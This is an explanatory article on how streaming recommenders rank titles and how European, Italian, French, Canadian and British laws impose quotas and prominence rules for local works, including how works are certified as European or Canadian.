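# Legal exposure quotas in streaming recommenders, and what they show about imposing outside values on an optimizer

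## How a streaming service decides what each viewer sees

A legal exposure quota requires a streaming service to give certain works, typically local or European ones, a minimum share of what it shows its users. A catalogue quota is weaker because it sets a minimum share of what the service holds, whether or not users ever see those works. Several governments have adopted such quotas, along with looser requirements to make these works easy to find.

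All of these rules have to work through the recommender, the software that selects and orders the titles, songs or videos on each user's screen. Companies train recommenders to predict and increase engagement, which means measured activity such as plays, watch time and return visits. A film's nationality affects the recommendations only to the extent that it helps predict who will press play. The law therefore adds a goal that engineers did not build the system to pursue, and the result depends a good deal on how the system works.

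A streaming service might license a French film for Germany, a first feature about a shipyard that is closing, with good reviews and no famous actors. When a subscriber in Leipzig who mostly watches crime series opens the app, the service chooses what to show her in several steps, and the film can drop out at any of them.

### From the catalogue to a shortlist

The film starts in the catalogue, with everything else the service may offer in that country. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) puts Netflix's American catalogue at about 7,000 titles. All six researchers worked for Netflix as employees or contractors, and most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies' own staff. Netflix explains in its help pages that members can always search everything available to them, so the Leipzig viewer could type in the film's name,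 but she has never heard of it.

The next step in most large systems is retrieval, in which fast, rough models each pick items the user might like. Items that none of them picks are not considered during that visit. *Gryphon* (2026) describes a music application where more than 15 retrieval models proposed 10,000 candidates per request, and a quick preliminary ranker passed 3,000 of them to the main ranker. A film catalogue is small enough to skip some of this. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker, tested on about a tenth of the service's traffic, that can score every title in a single pass.

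Other filters can be just as final. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a shelf of new discoveries in YouTube Music. In the standard version, a song got onto the shelf only if it was similar enough to an artist or song the listener already knew well. A film service that used the same rule to fill a "because you watched" row would drop the shipyard film here, since nothing in the viewer's history resembles it.

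### The score

The remaining titles go to the ranker, a larger model that predicts what the user would do with each one. On the YouTube Music shelf, it predicts the chance of a click, the time spent after a click, and several other things. A second model combines these predictions into one number, the "reward", and the system sorts by it.

In an invented example, the ranker estimates a 1.5% chance that she plays the film and 70 minutes of viewing if she does. For a new crime series, the estimates are 6% and 45 minutes. If the merged score were simply expected minutes, the film would get 1.05 and the series 2.7. The film would score lower because she is much less likely to start it, even though she would watch it for longer if she did.

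Minutes watched, too, are only a measurable proxy for the service's ultimate aim. Netflix depends on subscriptions, and *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) explains that its recommender optimizes signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies for keeping members over the long term. The company tunes these proxies carefully. In the reward system described in *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a series watched in one night gets a higher reward than a film watched for ten minutes, and an abandoned title gets a negative reward. A quota adds another proxy, a count of works or displays that stands in for whatever cultural good the legislator had in mind.

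### From a list to a page

After scoring, the service re-ranks the list to meet requirements that the individual scores do not capture. Spotify, for instance, reorders the shelves of its home page toward a chosen mix of music and podcasts. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) reports that this system has been in use since March 2025.

A film service must then turn the result into a page. Netflix's homepage consists of themed rows of ordered titles, and separate models have traditionally chosen the rows and the titles in them. The shipyard film therefore needs both a high place in its row and a row near the top of the page. It may come first in a row of French dramas while the row ranks thirtieth. According to Wang and colleagues, Netflix often generates the page only a few rows at a time, so if the viewer stops scrolling early,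 the service never generates row thirty.

An impression is one display of one work to one user. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a paper on Spotify's podcast recommendations, counts an impression when the recommendation appears on the user's screen. Exposure is a broader measure of how much a service shows a work to its users, often with extra weight for more visible positions.

Some positions on the page get far more engagement than others. Netflix puts the titles it recommends most strongly at the top of the page and, in most languages, at the left of each row. Zielnicki and colleagues report that most users engage with the first five titles of the first five rows, and that the vast majority of engagement with recommendations happens within the first ten titles of the first ten rows. Those positions hold at most 100 titles, or about 1.4% of the American catalogue.

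Weighting by position can greatly change the share of exposure a group of films is counted as having. If two of the ten places in a list hold French films and the user sees the whole list, French films have 20% of the impressions. A common weighting, and one of the kinds that Feijer and colleagues allow for, is one divided by the place's rank. With that weighting, the French films have 51% of the exposure if they are in places one and two, and 7% if they are in places nine and ten. Both lists would meet a quota defined only as "20% of recommendations".

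Netflix's researchers still attribute about 80% of viewing to recommendations, but that figure comes from a 2015 article and is best taken as a rough guide. Zielnicki and colleagues offer a newer and more informative estimate. In their model, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it. They also compared users to whom Netflix chose to recommend a title with average users who did not get the recommendation. Display alone accounted for only 6.8% of the difference in viewing. About half arose because the chosen users were more likely to watch the title anyway, and 41.9% because they responded more strongly to the recommendation. Displaying the shipyard film therefore increases its viewing, but the increase is much larger if the service chooses the right viewers.

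### Yesterday's pages in today's predictions

The ranker learns its predictions from logs of what users did with earlier pages, so it has plenty of evidence about titles the service showed often and very little about the rest. Popular titles generate far more data, which leads the system to over-recommend them. Researchers call this popularity bias.

Wang and colleagues trained a single model to compose the whole Netflix homepage, starting with past pages that had drawn a positive response. This teaches the model to produce pages like those the service already makes. They acknowledge that a model may degenerate if it is trained repeatedly on the output of its earlier versions. In a second stage, they trained it to estimate the value of each title, adding random titles as negative examples. A title that Netflix rarely displays appears as a random negative far more often than as a success,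 so its estimated value falls. The shipyard film would be penalized even though no viewer had rejected it. The method is reasonable because a high score for a niche title with little data is mostly noise, and lowering such estimates keeps titles from reaching the top of the page by chance.

Services try to counter this. The same Netflix model also represents each title by its synopsis, cast, transcript and video, so it has some basis for ranking a new film before anyone has watched it. Recommenders also explore, which means they occasionally show something at random to learn from the response. Spotify's re-ranker does this with a probability of 1.5%.

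Better models also help, up to a point. Aridor and colleagues analysed an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025, in which one group kept a frozen recommender and the other received every improvement. The improvements moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles and raised total viewing hours by 0.37%. Almost all of the gain in recommendations went to titles just below the hits, in the more popular half of the catalogue, and very little changed for the less popular half. If the shipyard film is in that less popular half, better recommendation technology may not help it find its audience.

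### Films, songs and uploads

Not every service works with the same kind of stock. Netflix and Amazon's Prime Video license or commission what they carry, title by title. Somebody at the company decided to take the French film, and signed a contract that names its producer. (The Netflix papers do not settle how Prime Video ranks its titles, and it would be a guess to assume that the two work alike.)

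Music services have far larger catalogues than video services, and much of the music is the same from one service to the next, so carrying a particular song means little. *Audience at the centre* (2026), a report by the consultancy Nordicity for Canada's broadcasting regulator, estimates that about 120,000 new tracks are added to Spotify each day. Much listening also happens in continuous streams, where the next track plays automatically. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), recommended playback makes up a large share of all listening time at Yandex Music, a Russian service. In such a stream, being recommended a track is almost the same as hearing it, unless the listener skips it. Recommendations can be heavily concentrated on a few artists. In a playlist recommender examined in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), 10% of artists receive 80% of the recommendations,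 but this was a research model, and the figure may not hold for any service in operation.

Anyone can upload videos to YouTube. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval model now in production there, which picks candidates from billions of videos and learns from the ones that users clicked. At that scale, nearly all of the selection happens at retrieval. Because YouTube does not buy each video, there is often no contract that identifies a video as French.

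### Aims that recommenders already serve

Streaming recommenders already served purposes other than engagement before the law added its own. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) sorts the objectives behind platforms' recommendations into sixteen categories. The first is a benchmark, the recommendation that an independent adviser would give. Each of the other fifteen may lead a platform to depart from it systematically. Some bring in money directly, such as steering users to the platform's own offers or selling places to sponsors. Others bring benefits later, such as making users dependent on the company's wider set of products. A last group concerns influence, welfare and integrity, and includes the public interest.

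Engagement and retention are among the fifteen departures. On this view, the ranking already served somebody's purpose before a quota changed it, so it was not a neutral picture of what viewers want. This weakens the complaint that a legal rule corrupts an impartial system. A quota can still harm viewers, since they would often enjoy the titles with high predicted engagement that it moves down.

The taxonomy sorts possible motives but does not measure how much weight a given service puts on each. Franck and Peitz stress that outsiders often cannot tell whether a prominent place reflects relevance, payment or favour to the platform's own products. A service has an incentive to promote titles it owns, because if viewers are content with them, it needs outside suppliers less when their licences come up for renewal. Nordicity, which drew on 48 interviews and three roundtables, reports that services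 tend to invest most in works they own. That finding concerns promotion in general and does not establish that any particular ranker gives owned titles a bonus.

Streaming services have other documented aims. At Netflix, Li and colleagues reweighted the training rewards to balance films, series, games, live events and podcasts, and named "exposure fairness across content types" as a business objective. Feijer and colleagues note that earlier re-rankers took their target mix from product requirements, including exposure goals for each type of content. A similar goal for European works instead of podcasts would look much like an exposure quota. Nordicity found that local programming teams in Canada also build shelves and collections by hand to highlight Canadian and Indigenous titles.

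### Where a legal rule can enter

A rule about the catalogue applies at the earliest stage and has the least effect on what each viewer sees. It may be why the service licensed the shipyard film, but it doesn't have to change the Leipzig viewer's page.

A rule about candidates would reserve places on the shortlist for qualifying works. This is technically possible, since Google's engineers could already make YouTube Music's retrieval models return only items with a given attribute, and used this to fetch songs by selected artists. The film would then get a score, but might still rank below the crime series. A rule about ranking takes effect once the works are ranked, by moving qualifying ones up the finished list.

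A more indirect method is to change the objective the model is trained on. The service could, for instance, give plays of French films more weight in training, much as Netflix adjusts weights to balance its content types. The effect can spread through the whole system, but nobody can promise how large it will be. Wang and colleagues write that training signals can make a model more likely to follow a rule, but "they cannot guarantee strict compliance".

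The service uses the page layout to guarantee that its business rules are followed. As its model composes the homepage, the software blocks every choice that would break a rule. To fix a row of popular games in second position, it blocks all other rows at that position. The same method could place a row of French films there, but the scores would still decide which films come first in the row.

Some of these points of entry are more likely to last than others. In a live experiment at Yandex Music, a single model handled retrieval, preliminary ranking and ranking, and the Netflix homepage model chooses rows and titles together. A law that regulates "the ranking stage" may one day have no such stage to apply to. In its live test, however, the Netflix model still worked from the existing lists of eligible rows and titles. It also changed the balance between new and established titles, and between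 films and series, which nobody had intended.

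## What the laws require

Lawmakers mostly regulate what an outsider can see, such as a catalogue, a homepage or a row of suggestions, and not the recommender's internal stages. In addition to catalogue quotas, they use prominence rules, which require a service to put qualifying works (those that count toward the obligation) where users readily see them. An outcome rule specifies a result, such as audiences being able to find Canadian programs easily, and the service decides how to achieve it.

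A regulator can check a catalogue quota with a list of titles and their countries of origin. Prominence is harder to measure, and there is no agreed way to measure outcomes. Plain exposure quotas are rare. The nearest equivalents in Italy and Germany are optional, and the French decree sets no number.

### Thirty percent of the catalogue

Article 13(1) of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive covers on-demand video services. The 2010 version let countries choose how these services should promote European works, whether through funding, a share of the catalogue or prominence. The 2018 version requires services to reserve at least 30% of their catalogues for European works and to give those works prominence, a term the directive does not define.

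In guidelines of July 2020, the European Commission chose to measure the share of European works in a catalogue by number of titles. The Commission's *Detailed reporting on the application of Articles 13, 16 and 17* (2024) sets out the method. A film is one title, and so is one season of a series. A film therefore counts as much as a season of a drama that cost twenty times more, although national authorities may give extra weight to expensive series. A service with several national catalogues must calculate the share for each one, so European titles offered only in Spain do not raise its figure in Germany.

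The 30% quota requires at least three European titles for every seven others. If a service at exactly 30% licenses 70 American films, it needs 30 more European titles to stay there. The calculation doesn't depend on what people watch or what the service shows them, so a service could meet the quota and still show a given viewer no European work anywhere she is likely to look.

Some countries require more. France requires 60% European works and 40% works originally in French. The French-speaking part of Belgium is raising its quota from 30% to 40% over five years and reserves a third of it for French-speaking Belgian works. AGCOM's *Regolamento in materia di obblighi di programmazione ed investimento* (2022), the Italian regulator's rulebook, counts only European works from the past five years toward the 30%, except on services that charge per title. Half of that share must be Italian works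 by independent producers.

The effect of the 30% floor is hard to tell. National authorities reported an average European share of 64% in 2021, but their figures covered only 37% of the services that had to comply, and these tended to be small local ones. A better figure comes from a study for the European Commission, which found an average of 35%, barely above the minimum, across the catalogues of 1,062 services in 22 countries in February 2023. Shares varied widely between services. Disney+ had 12% and Apple TV+ 14% in both Italy and Ireland, while Amazon's Prime Video had 53% in Italy and 28% in Ireland. These are researchers' counts, based on their own definition of a European co-production, and do not establish that any company broke the law.

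A provider must follow the national version of the country where it has its legal base. Netflix falls under Dutch jurisdiction, and the Dutch authorities report on all its national catalogues. If the service in Leipzig had the same legal base, its duty to its German subscriber would come from Dutch law, which requires services to bring European works to the public's attention. The French 60% likewise applies only to services under French jurisdiction. However, the directive lets countries demand financial contributions to production from any service that targets their audience, even if it is based abroad. France asked subscription services to spend 20–25% of their French turnover on European or French works.

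Small services are exempt from the quota. The guidelines suggest exempting those with a yearly turnover below €2 million or less than 1% of the national audience. Countries can also exempt services whose subject makes the rule pointless, as Austria did for sports services. Penalties vary by country. In 2020 and 2021, the highest fine for an on-demand service was €34,940 in Malta and €10,000 in Slovakia, while Bulgaria had no sanction. Fines of that size give a global company little financial reason to comply.

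The directive gives the Commission until 19 December 2026 to evaluate the whole scheme and, where appropriate, to propose changes.

### Prominence by any means

The directive's preamble suggests ways to achieve prominence: a section for European works that users can reach from the homepage, a search tool that finds them, a place for them in advertising campaigns, or a minimum share of the works promoted with banners. Most countries have gone no further than these suggestions. ERGA's *Transposition and implementation of Article 13(1) of the new AVMSD* (2021), a survey by the association of Europe's audiovisual regulators, received answers from 21 countries. In 17 of them, services could use any means they found appropriate, and in eight of those 17, the law or draft law named no criteria.

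Where national laws give details, they differ considerably. Austria requires a clear label on European works. Croatia's draft law called for promotion on the catalogue's cover page. Germany describes a special section on the main page, combined with either a search function for European works or a 30% share for them in main-page categories such as "new", "popular" and "recommendations". The 30% share comes close to an exposure quota, but the search function is much easier to provide and doesn't require a service to change its recommendations.

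Services have generally favoured the easy measures. In the data that countries sent to the European Commission, the most common method was a dedicated section in 2020 and a search option in 2021. Researchers who posed as customers of the most popular subscription services in 15 countries found that, on average, 40% of the services had a homepage section for European or national works, and 49% let users filter by country or region. Such a section appeared on 90% of Prime Video's homepages and 86% of Netflix's, but never on Disney+ or Mubi.

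Mubi had no European shelf, although its catalogue had the highest European share of any service present in several countries, at 64% in Italy. A service for cinephiles has little need for such a shelf when most of what it offers is European, yet a regulator who counted shelves would rank Mubi below Prime Video. Counting shelves also reveals little about how many people see them, because the recommender still decides where a shelf appears unless the rule fixes its position.

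### Points in Italy, agreements in France

Italy tried to measure prominence with a points system. *Prominence of European works and of services of general interest* (Cole, Costa e Silva and colleagues, 2022) traces the system to 2015, when AGCOM, the communications regulator, worked with services, authors and producers to draw up a list of display and promotion measures, each worth points. The scheme was voluntary at first, and a high enough score reduced the service's other quotas. Since 2019 every service under Italian jurisdiction has had to reach a minimum score.

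AGCOM's *Definizione dei criteri tecnici ed editoriali di messa in rilievo* (2018) contains the full points table, in a version from the April before the compulsory system began. A service needed 10 points from the catalogue measures and 15 from the promotion measures.

| Group | Measure | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | European works are at least 30% of all works that the catalogue makes visible with posters, trailers and the like | 7 |
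| Catalogue | European works are at least 20% of those highlighted in the main sections | 7 |
| Catalogue | A permanent homepage section or banner leads to all European works | 4 |
| Catalogue | European works stay available for at least seven days | 3 |
| Catalogue | Users can search the whole catalogue by nationality | 3 |
| Catalogue | The basic information about a work shows its European origin | 3 |
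| Promotion | A yearly event of about a month features only European works | 6 |
| Promotion | European works are at least 20% of those promoted on television, radio, in magazines and so on | 5 |
| Promotion | Trailers for European works run before other titles, about once a month | 5 |
| Promotion | Social media campaigns for the catalogue highlight European works | 5 |
| Promotion | European works are at least 20% of suggestions based on a user's past viewing | 5 |
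| Promotion | Themed collections mix European and other works | 4 |
| Promotion | European works are at least 30% of those featured in messages to users | 4 |
| Promotion | The service offers reviews or ratings of European works | 3 |

The 20% share of suggestions based on past viewing is the only item that directly concerns personalized recommendations. It is worth 5 of the 37 points available for promotion, the same as social media campaigns, and it is optional. A service can earn 15 promotion points from a yearly event, social media campaigns and some mixed collections. It can earn 10 catalogue points from a banner, a search filter and a promise to keep European films for at least a week. With these points, a service could pass both parts without changing how it ranks any title.

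The two seven-point measures concern what users see, but they don't account for position, so a poster at the bottom of the page counts as much as one at the top.

The Italian approach is at least practical, because a service knows in advance exactly what will satisfy the regulator, and the regulator can change the weights without going back to parliament. The AGCOM rules of December 2022 keep the list of measures, which includes a homepage section or a search category, plus a share of advertising. They still require prominence "regardless" of any methods or algorithms that a service uses for personalization, so a company cannot argue that an algorithm chose what to show. When AGCOM first checked, in 2020, every service under its jurisdiction had complied. That is not very surprising given how easily the 2018 points add up, although Italian fines are also serious. Cole and colleagues report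 that they run up to €5 million, or 1% of yearly revenue if that is more.

A French decree of June 2021 requires European or French-language works to make up a "substantial proportion" of the works that on-demand services promote. A work counts as promoted if the service displays more than its title. The obligation applies "at any time", so a service cannot offset eleven months of low promotion with heavy promotion in the twelfth. The decree lists the homepage, recommendations ("individualized or not"), search results and promotional campaigns as places where services can give these works prominence.

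The decree does not put a figure on "substantial". It leaves the conditions to the agreement that each service signs with Arcom, the French regulator. The terms can therefore differ between services, and a reader cannot tell from the decree alone whether the shipyard film's chances have changed. If a service breaks the rule, Arcom first issues a formal notice. It can then fine the service, suspend it for up to a month, or terminate the agreement.

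The Italian rule sets precise numbers, but a service may choose not to adopt them. The French rule binds every covered service, though its public text gives no number. An individual agreement can take account of how a particular service works, but it makes it harder for outsiders to compare services or know what the law requires.

### Outcomes without targets in Canada

Canada's Online Streaming Act, in force since April 2023, brought foreign streaming services under the country's Broadcasting Act. It allows the CRTC, the federal broadcasting regulator, to impose conditions on how a service presents programs, including how discoverable it makes Canadian ones. Discoverability is how likely users are to come across a work, even when they are not looking for it. The Act forbids the CRTC from requiring a specific algorithm or source code.

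How much that prohibition protects is debatable. In June 2022, while the bill was before Parliament, Ian Scott, then the CRTC's chair, told a Senate committee that he did not want to manipulate the companies' algorithms, but wanted the companies to manipulate them to produce a particular outcome. Critics of the bill seized on the remark, and it accurately describes an outcome rule. The service can choose its method but can no longer rank by engagement alone, because the rule would be unnecessary if the existing ranking already produced the outcome.

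The CRTC released the framework in May 2026, after 135 written submissions and a hearing of about three weeks. *The Path Forward* (2026) expects everyone in the broadcasting system to work toward three outcomes. Audiences should be able to find and access a full range of Canadian and Indigenous works and services easily. Services should present and promote these works prominently. They should also openly measure the works' availability, prominence and consumption, and the effect of their own efforts.

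The CRTC set no percentage for any of this. It called industry-wide targets "premature" because there is no accepted method for measuring visibility and many services cannot reliably tell which works are officially Canadian. Instead, it laid out four stages. The first is the framework. In the second, each service takes baseline measurements and makes concrete commitments, which the CRTC will write into conditions specific to that service. In the third, the service carries out its commitments and reports on whether they worked, and the CRTC can adjust the conditions if they did not. The fourth is a review of the whole sector, due after three years of measurement and reporting, at which the CRTC will decide whether common requirements are needed. Commissioner Bram Abramson agreed with the direction but dissented over the delay in building shared data standards.

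The second stage will determine how much the policy requires of services in practice. A service might commit to a share of impressions, a viewing target, or only a marketing plan, and the published examples allow any of these. They include counting impressions of Canadian works and the share that lead to a click, setting targets for viewing or listening, and giving Canadian services a percentage of prominent advertising space. Music may get further rules, since the CRTC is considering audio in a separate proceeding.

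The policy is stricter than most European law in one respect, because it says that Canadian works should not be limited to "Canada-specific silos". A Canadian thriller should appear in the thriller row as well as the Canadian one, and be treated equitably alongside titles the platform owns. In an earlier survey that ERGA summarizes, some European providers objected to dedicated sections, pointing out that users do not actively look for European content and so do not visit them. That is an equally good reason to put qualifying works into the ordinary recommendations, which is a much deeper intervention.

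### Quebec's quotas and their substitutes

Quebec adopted its own law, Bill 109, in December 2025 without waiting for the federal process. The law lets the provincial government set quotas for original French-language content by regulation, so ministers can change the numbers without a new statute. A company can offer substitute measures instead of meeting the standard requirement. Quebec's legal authority is less certain than the federal government's, because Canadian courts have long treated broadcasting as a federal matter.

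This kind of substitution is common. France lets a service negotiate its 60% and 40% catalogue quotas downward if it commits to investing in new French-language works by independent producers. In Italy's voluntary scheme, giving works prominence lowered a service's other quotas. This flexibility makes sense for services as different as a film library and a music stream, and it spares companies from quotas that fit their business badly. But it also treats paying for a work and showing it to people as interchangeable, so an investment commitment could fund the shipyard film's whole budget and the service could still place it in row thirty.

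### From television menus to feeds in Britain

The television regulator introduced the first British prominence rules in 1997, for on-screen programme guides. The Communications Act 2003 required its successor, Ofcom, to write a code that favoured the public service channels in those guides. The Media Act 2024 applies the same idea to smart televisions and streaming sticks, whose interfaces must give appropriate prominence to the public broadcasters' apps, such as BBC iPlayer.

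Here services qualify rather than individual works. This makes the rule simpler to apply, because there are only a handful of apps and a television's menu has fixed positions. Anyone can check by switching on a new set and looking for iPlayer. France has a similar law for smart televisions, speakers and app stores, with fines of up to 3% of turnover, or 5% for a repeated breach. Cole and colleagues report that the European Commission objected to the draft decree in July 2022, arguing that applying it to foreign operators would probably restrict the free movement of services without justification.

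Making an app prominent doesn't help viewers who watch only YouTube. Ofcom made this point in July 2025, when it recommended that public service programmes should also be easy to find on YouTube, by law if necessary. In June 2026 the government published a green paper, a consultation document that comes before any bill, on whether they should be easy to find in feeds too.

A feed is much harder to regulate than a menu. It has no permanent place to reserve, and each user gets a different one, so a prominence rule would have to alter the ranking itself. The main argument for regulating feeds anyway is that the older rules worked only because people passed through the menu. If audiences now start from a feed, leaving feeds out amounts to letting the policy lapse. One objection is that moving one video up a feed pushes another down, and on an open platform the video that loses its place is often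 by an independent creator with no broadcaster behind them. Another is that a rule for feeds gives the state, or a body it appoints, a say in which news people come across while looking for something else.

Cole and colleagues think mandated prominence for public broadcasters suits Britain, which has several with different funding and duties. They warn that it could be a problem in countries where the public broadcaster is not independent of the government.

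China's regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to uphold "mainstream" values and to present content that reflects them in conspicuous places, including the first screen, lists of trending topics and pop-up windows. The French decree lists rather similar places, but France selects by language and origin and leaves a film free to attack the government. This difference is enormous, but it lies entirely in the definition of what qualifies, so an engineer could implement both rules with the same software.

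### The arguments for and against

The case for these laws starts from the size of streaming catalogues. When a country had three channels, a programme that got on the air had an audience. In a catalogue of thousands, Cole and colleagues write, a work can remain available but escape viewers' attention until nobody can find it in practice. The parties before the CRTC generally agreed that availability alone is not enough, but disagreed about who should decide on the remedy.

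Supporters of quotas also argue that engagement is an incomplete measure of value. A recommender estimates what one person will do with the next hour, while supporters want a society to be represented on screen and to hear a variety of voices. Part of that benefit goes to people other than the viewer, and individual clicks don't record it. This is a reasonable ground for intervention, but supporters sometimes overstate what it proves. It doesn't settle whether displaying more local works, as opposed to financing better ones, produces the missing benefit.

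Services object that forced promotion damages their users' trust. Those in the survey summarized by ERGA worried that promoting unpopular titles would harm their reputation, and also mentioned the expense of buying enough attractive European works. The worry about trust is plausible, but its seriousness depends on who sees the titles. Recommendations work much better on well-chosen viewers, so a rule that shows everyone the same row of French films is likely to annoy more people and win the films fewer viewers than one that lets the service look for people who might enjoy them.

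That supports the companies' usual request for flexibility. Foreign services told the CRTC that they already help users discover Canadian works and that any further duties should fit each platform. Some large Canadian companies took similar positions. Rogers and Cogeco, which sell television packages, preferred a market-driven approach, and Bell wanted principles rather than prescriptive rules. The Independent Broadcast Group, speaking for smaller channels, complained that distributors give their own channels better places than independent ones. If that is right, a market-driven approach would let companies decide the prominence of works they compete with.

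Program makers also disagree about what they want. The Directors Guild of Canada asked that platforms report on how their recommendations make works easier to find, but both it and the public broadcaster CBC insisted that spending on discoverability should not reduce money for production. Documentary makers proposed a separate fund for promotion. Many Canadians who earn their living on YouTube opposed the Online Streaming Act outright. Most of their viewers live abroad, so they had little to gain from preferential treatment in Canada and much to lose if other countries adopted similar rules. The government later directed the CRTC not to regulate the programs of social media creators, which removed the most immediate threat to them and left much of what Canadians watch outside the policy.

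The United States trade representative has listed the Canadian law as a trade barrier. The North American trade agreement exempts Canada's cultural industries from its ordinary rules, but it allows the other parties to respond to a cultural measure with one of equivalent commercial effect. The response doesn't have to target culture, so a requirement to display a row of Canadian dramas could lead to measures against Canadian exporters of lumber or steel.

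## Deciding which works count

All of these rules depend on labels. A recommender can favour the shipyard film only if somebody has decided that it is European and marked it that way in the service's database. The legal definitions are based mostly on who made a work, who controlled the production and who paid for it. Viewers cannot see any of this on the screen, and the service may not know it either.

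### European works

Under the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, a work can count if it comes from an EU country or from another European country that belongs to the Council of Europe's convention on cross-border television. Most of its authors and workers must live in these countries. It must also meet at least one of three conditions: producers based in these countries made it, they supervised and actually controlled its production, or they paid most of the costs of a co-production that no outside producer controlled.

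A work's language, setting and subject don't affect whether it counts as European. A series in English about Texas ranchers is European if a Madrid company makes it and most of the people who worked on it live in Europe, even if an American studio owns the company.

Co-productions are harder to classify. If an American partner paid 60% of the shipyard film's budget, the film could still qualify if the French producer actually controlled the production. The producers settle control in a contract that a streaming service licensing the film may never see. A film made under a treaty between an EU country and a country outside Europe also counts as European if the EU partners paid most of the cost and no outsider controlled it. If the shipyard film were made with a Canadian partner under such a treaty, it could count as European in the EU and also as Canadian in Canada.

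Britain has left the EU but still belongs to the television convention, so British works count as European. They make a large difference to the 30% quota. Grece (2025), in *Film and TV content in TVOD, SVOD and FOD catalogues*, a report for the European Audiovisual Observatory, examined what video services in 25 EU countries offered in June 2025. EU works made up 22% of the titles in their catalogues. Works from the rest of Europe, mainly Britain, added 10%. Without them, the catalogues taken together would fall well short of the minimum. (The figures combine free, rental and subscription services, so they don't tell us whether any one company complies.)

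Grece assigned each title to the first production country listed in its record. Researchers who handle 200,000 titles need some such shortcut, and Grece acknowledges that it is only a proxy. It can misclassify co-productions, the works whose status is most open to dispute. Services have no official list to consult, because the directive creates no European certificate. They generally classify their own titles and report the results to a national regulator.

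The definition may change. In June 2026 the European affairs committee of France's National Assembly voted for a resolution to revise it, according to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / Directive SMA* (2026). However, Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026) reported in November that the European Commission has put off its revision of the whole directive to the first quarter of 2027.

### Canadian programs and songs

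Canada certifies most programs one by one. Producers can apply to the CRTC or to CAVCO, the office that certifies productions for a federal tax credit. The heritage minister can also certify a production on the advice of Telefilm Canada, the federal film agency that administers the country's co-production treaties. Programs that Canadian broadcasters make entirely themselves need no certificate if they meet the criteria.

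Under the existing system, a production generally needs six points out of ten, which it earns by giving key creative jobs to Canadians. In November 2025 the CRTC (2025) decided to replace this with a percentage of the points available, usually 60%, because small productions often don't have all the jobs on the list.

The CRTC gives an example with nine points available: two each for the director and screenwriter, and one each for two lead performers, the director of photography, the composer and the editor. If only the director, the screenwriter and the first lead are Canadian, the production scores five out of nine, or 55.6%, and fails. With a Canadian composer, it would score six and pass. The new system also gives a bonus for Canadian characters in a Canadian setting, so the production could instead get its sixth point by telling a story about Canadians in Halifax.

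Canadians must also hold at least 20% of the copyright. If they hold half or less, the points threshold rises to 80%, and the director and screenwriter must both be Canadian. In the nine-point example, a production needs six points if Canadians own 51% of the copyright, but eight if they own 50%. These terms replace the older rules for joint ventures with foreign producers, which did not protect Canadian copyright.

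The CRTC will use the old system until new regulations take effect. The tax credit has stricter ownership rules, which require a Canadian company to hold all the copyright for 25 years. In February 2026 the tax credit also still used the ten-point scale. Fasken's *Canadian broadcasting regulation in 2025 and implications for the year ahead* (2026) describes the resulting mismatch between the regulator and the tax credit. A series could be Canadian for the regulator but not for the tax credit, so a database with a single "Canadian" field could not record both results.

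AI makes it harder to classify works by counting the people who made them. Under CRTC policy, humans should fill the key creative positions and keep creative control, but they may use AI as a tool. The Independent Broadcast Group had argued that AI-generated material should not affect a program's status as long as the people using the tool are Canadian. A technology industry association thought it impractical to assign AI output a nationality.

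Whether a production that uses AI qualifies could depend on how the CRTC counts the points. Suppose a production with five points out of nine replaces its foreign composer with AI. If the CRTC still includes the composer's point in the total, the production fails as before. If it decides that the production has no composer, the score rises to five out of eight, or 62.5%, and the production passes. The European definition doesn't mention AI. It depends on where the authors and workers live, so it is awkward to apply to a film with very few of either.

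Canada's radio regulations apply a test called MAPL (music, artist, performance, lyrics) to songs. A "Canadian musical selection" must generally meet two of four conditions: a Canadian composed all the music, a Canadian is the main performer, the song was recorded in Canada or performed live on air there, and a Canadian wrote all the lyrics. In the early 1990s, the test excluded hits by Bryan Adams, one of Canada's most famous singers, because he had written them with a foreign partner and recorded them mostly abroad. The CRTC later relaxed the rule for such collaborations. The opening remarks in the CRTC's *Transcription, Audience du 18 septembre 2025* (2025) list the definition and the effects of AI on audio among the subjects of a hearing on music.

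### Certificates that never reach the database

A recommender can use a certificate only if the service receives it as data. The film industry has standard identification numbers for titles, such as ISAN and EIDR. Apple, the telecoms company Telus and the Canadian Media Producers Association told the CRTC that no trusted source connects those numbers to a program's certification status. Several participants in the same proceeding said they did not receive accurate data on certified programs, and so decided for themselves what to promote as Canadian.

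That is the industry's own account. The CRTC concluded more narrowly that not all services use standard definitions, so the rows and playlists they present as Canadian may include works that don't meet the official definition. It gave no figure for how many. For example, an editor might add an American series to the Canadian row because it was filmed in Vancouver, and leave out a certified Canadian series because it is set in Boston.

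The majority of commissioners put off common targets partly because there were no standard definitions. Broadcasters, funds, certifying offices and technology companies each hold part of the data, and the majority wanted them to work out standards together. It announced a voluntary working group on film and television data, with details to follow. Apple, Amazon and Google had warned that having to supply data could be burdensome and interfere with their contracts with rights holders, although Amazon said it was willing to join such a group. For music, the CRTC is developing an open database to help services identify Canadian songs.

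Commissioner Abramson, who dissented over the delay, pointed out that online tools can find a song from a hummed melody, yet their developers have no data feed identifying which songs are Canadian. Each company could solve this alone at considerable expense, or they could share the cost of one solution. He regarded the lack of a shared system as a coordination failure that the regulator had the power to fix.

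Abramson worried most about the commitments that the CRTC will negotiate with each service. Without shared labels and metrics, each company may propose its own definition of a Canadian work, measure of prominence and form of report. One service might announce that 12% of its impressions went to certified programs, and another that 15% went to anything with a Canadian star. The regulator could not tell which had done more. Abramson feared that regulation would turn into a series of private negotiations, and that companies' own practices would become established before anyone had agreed on a standard.

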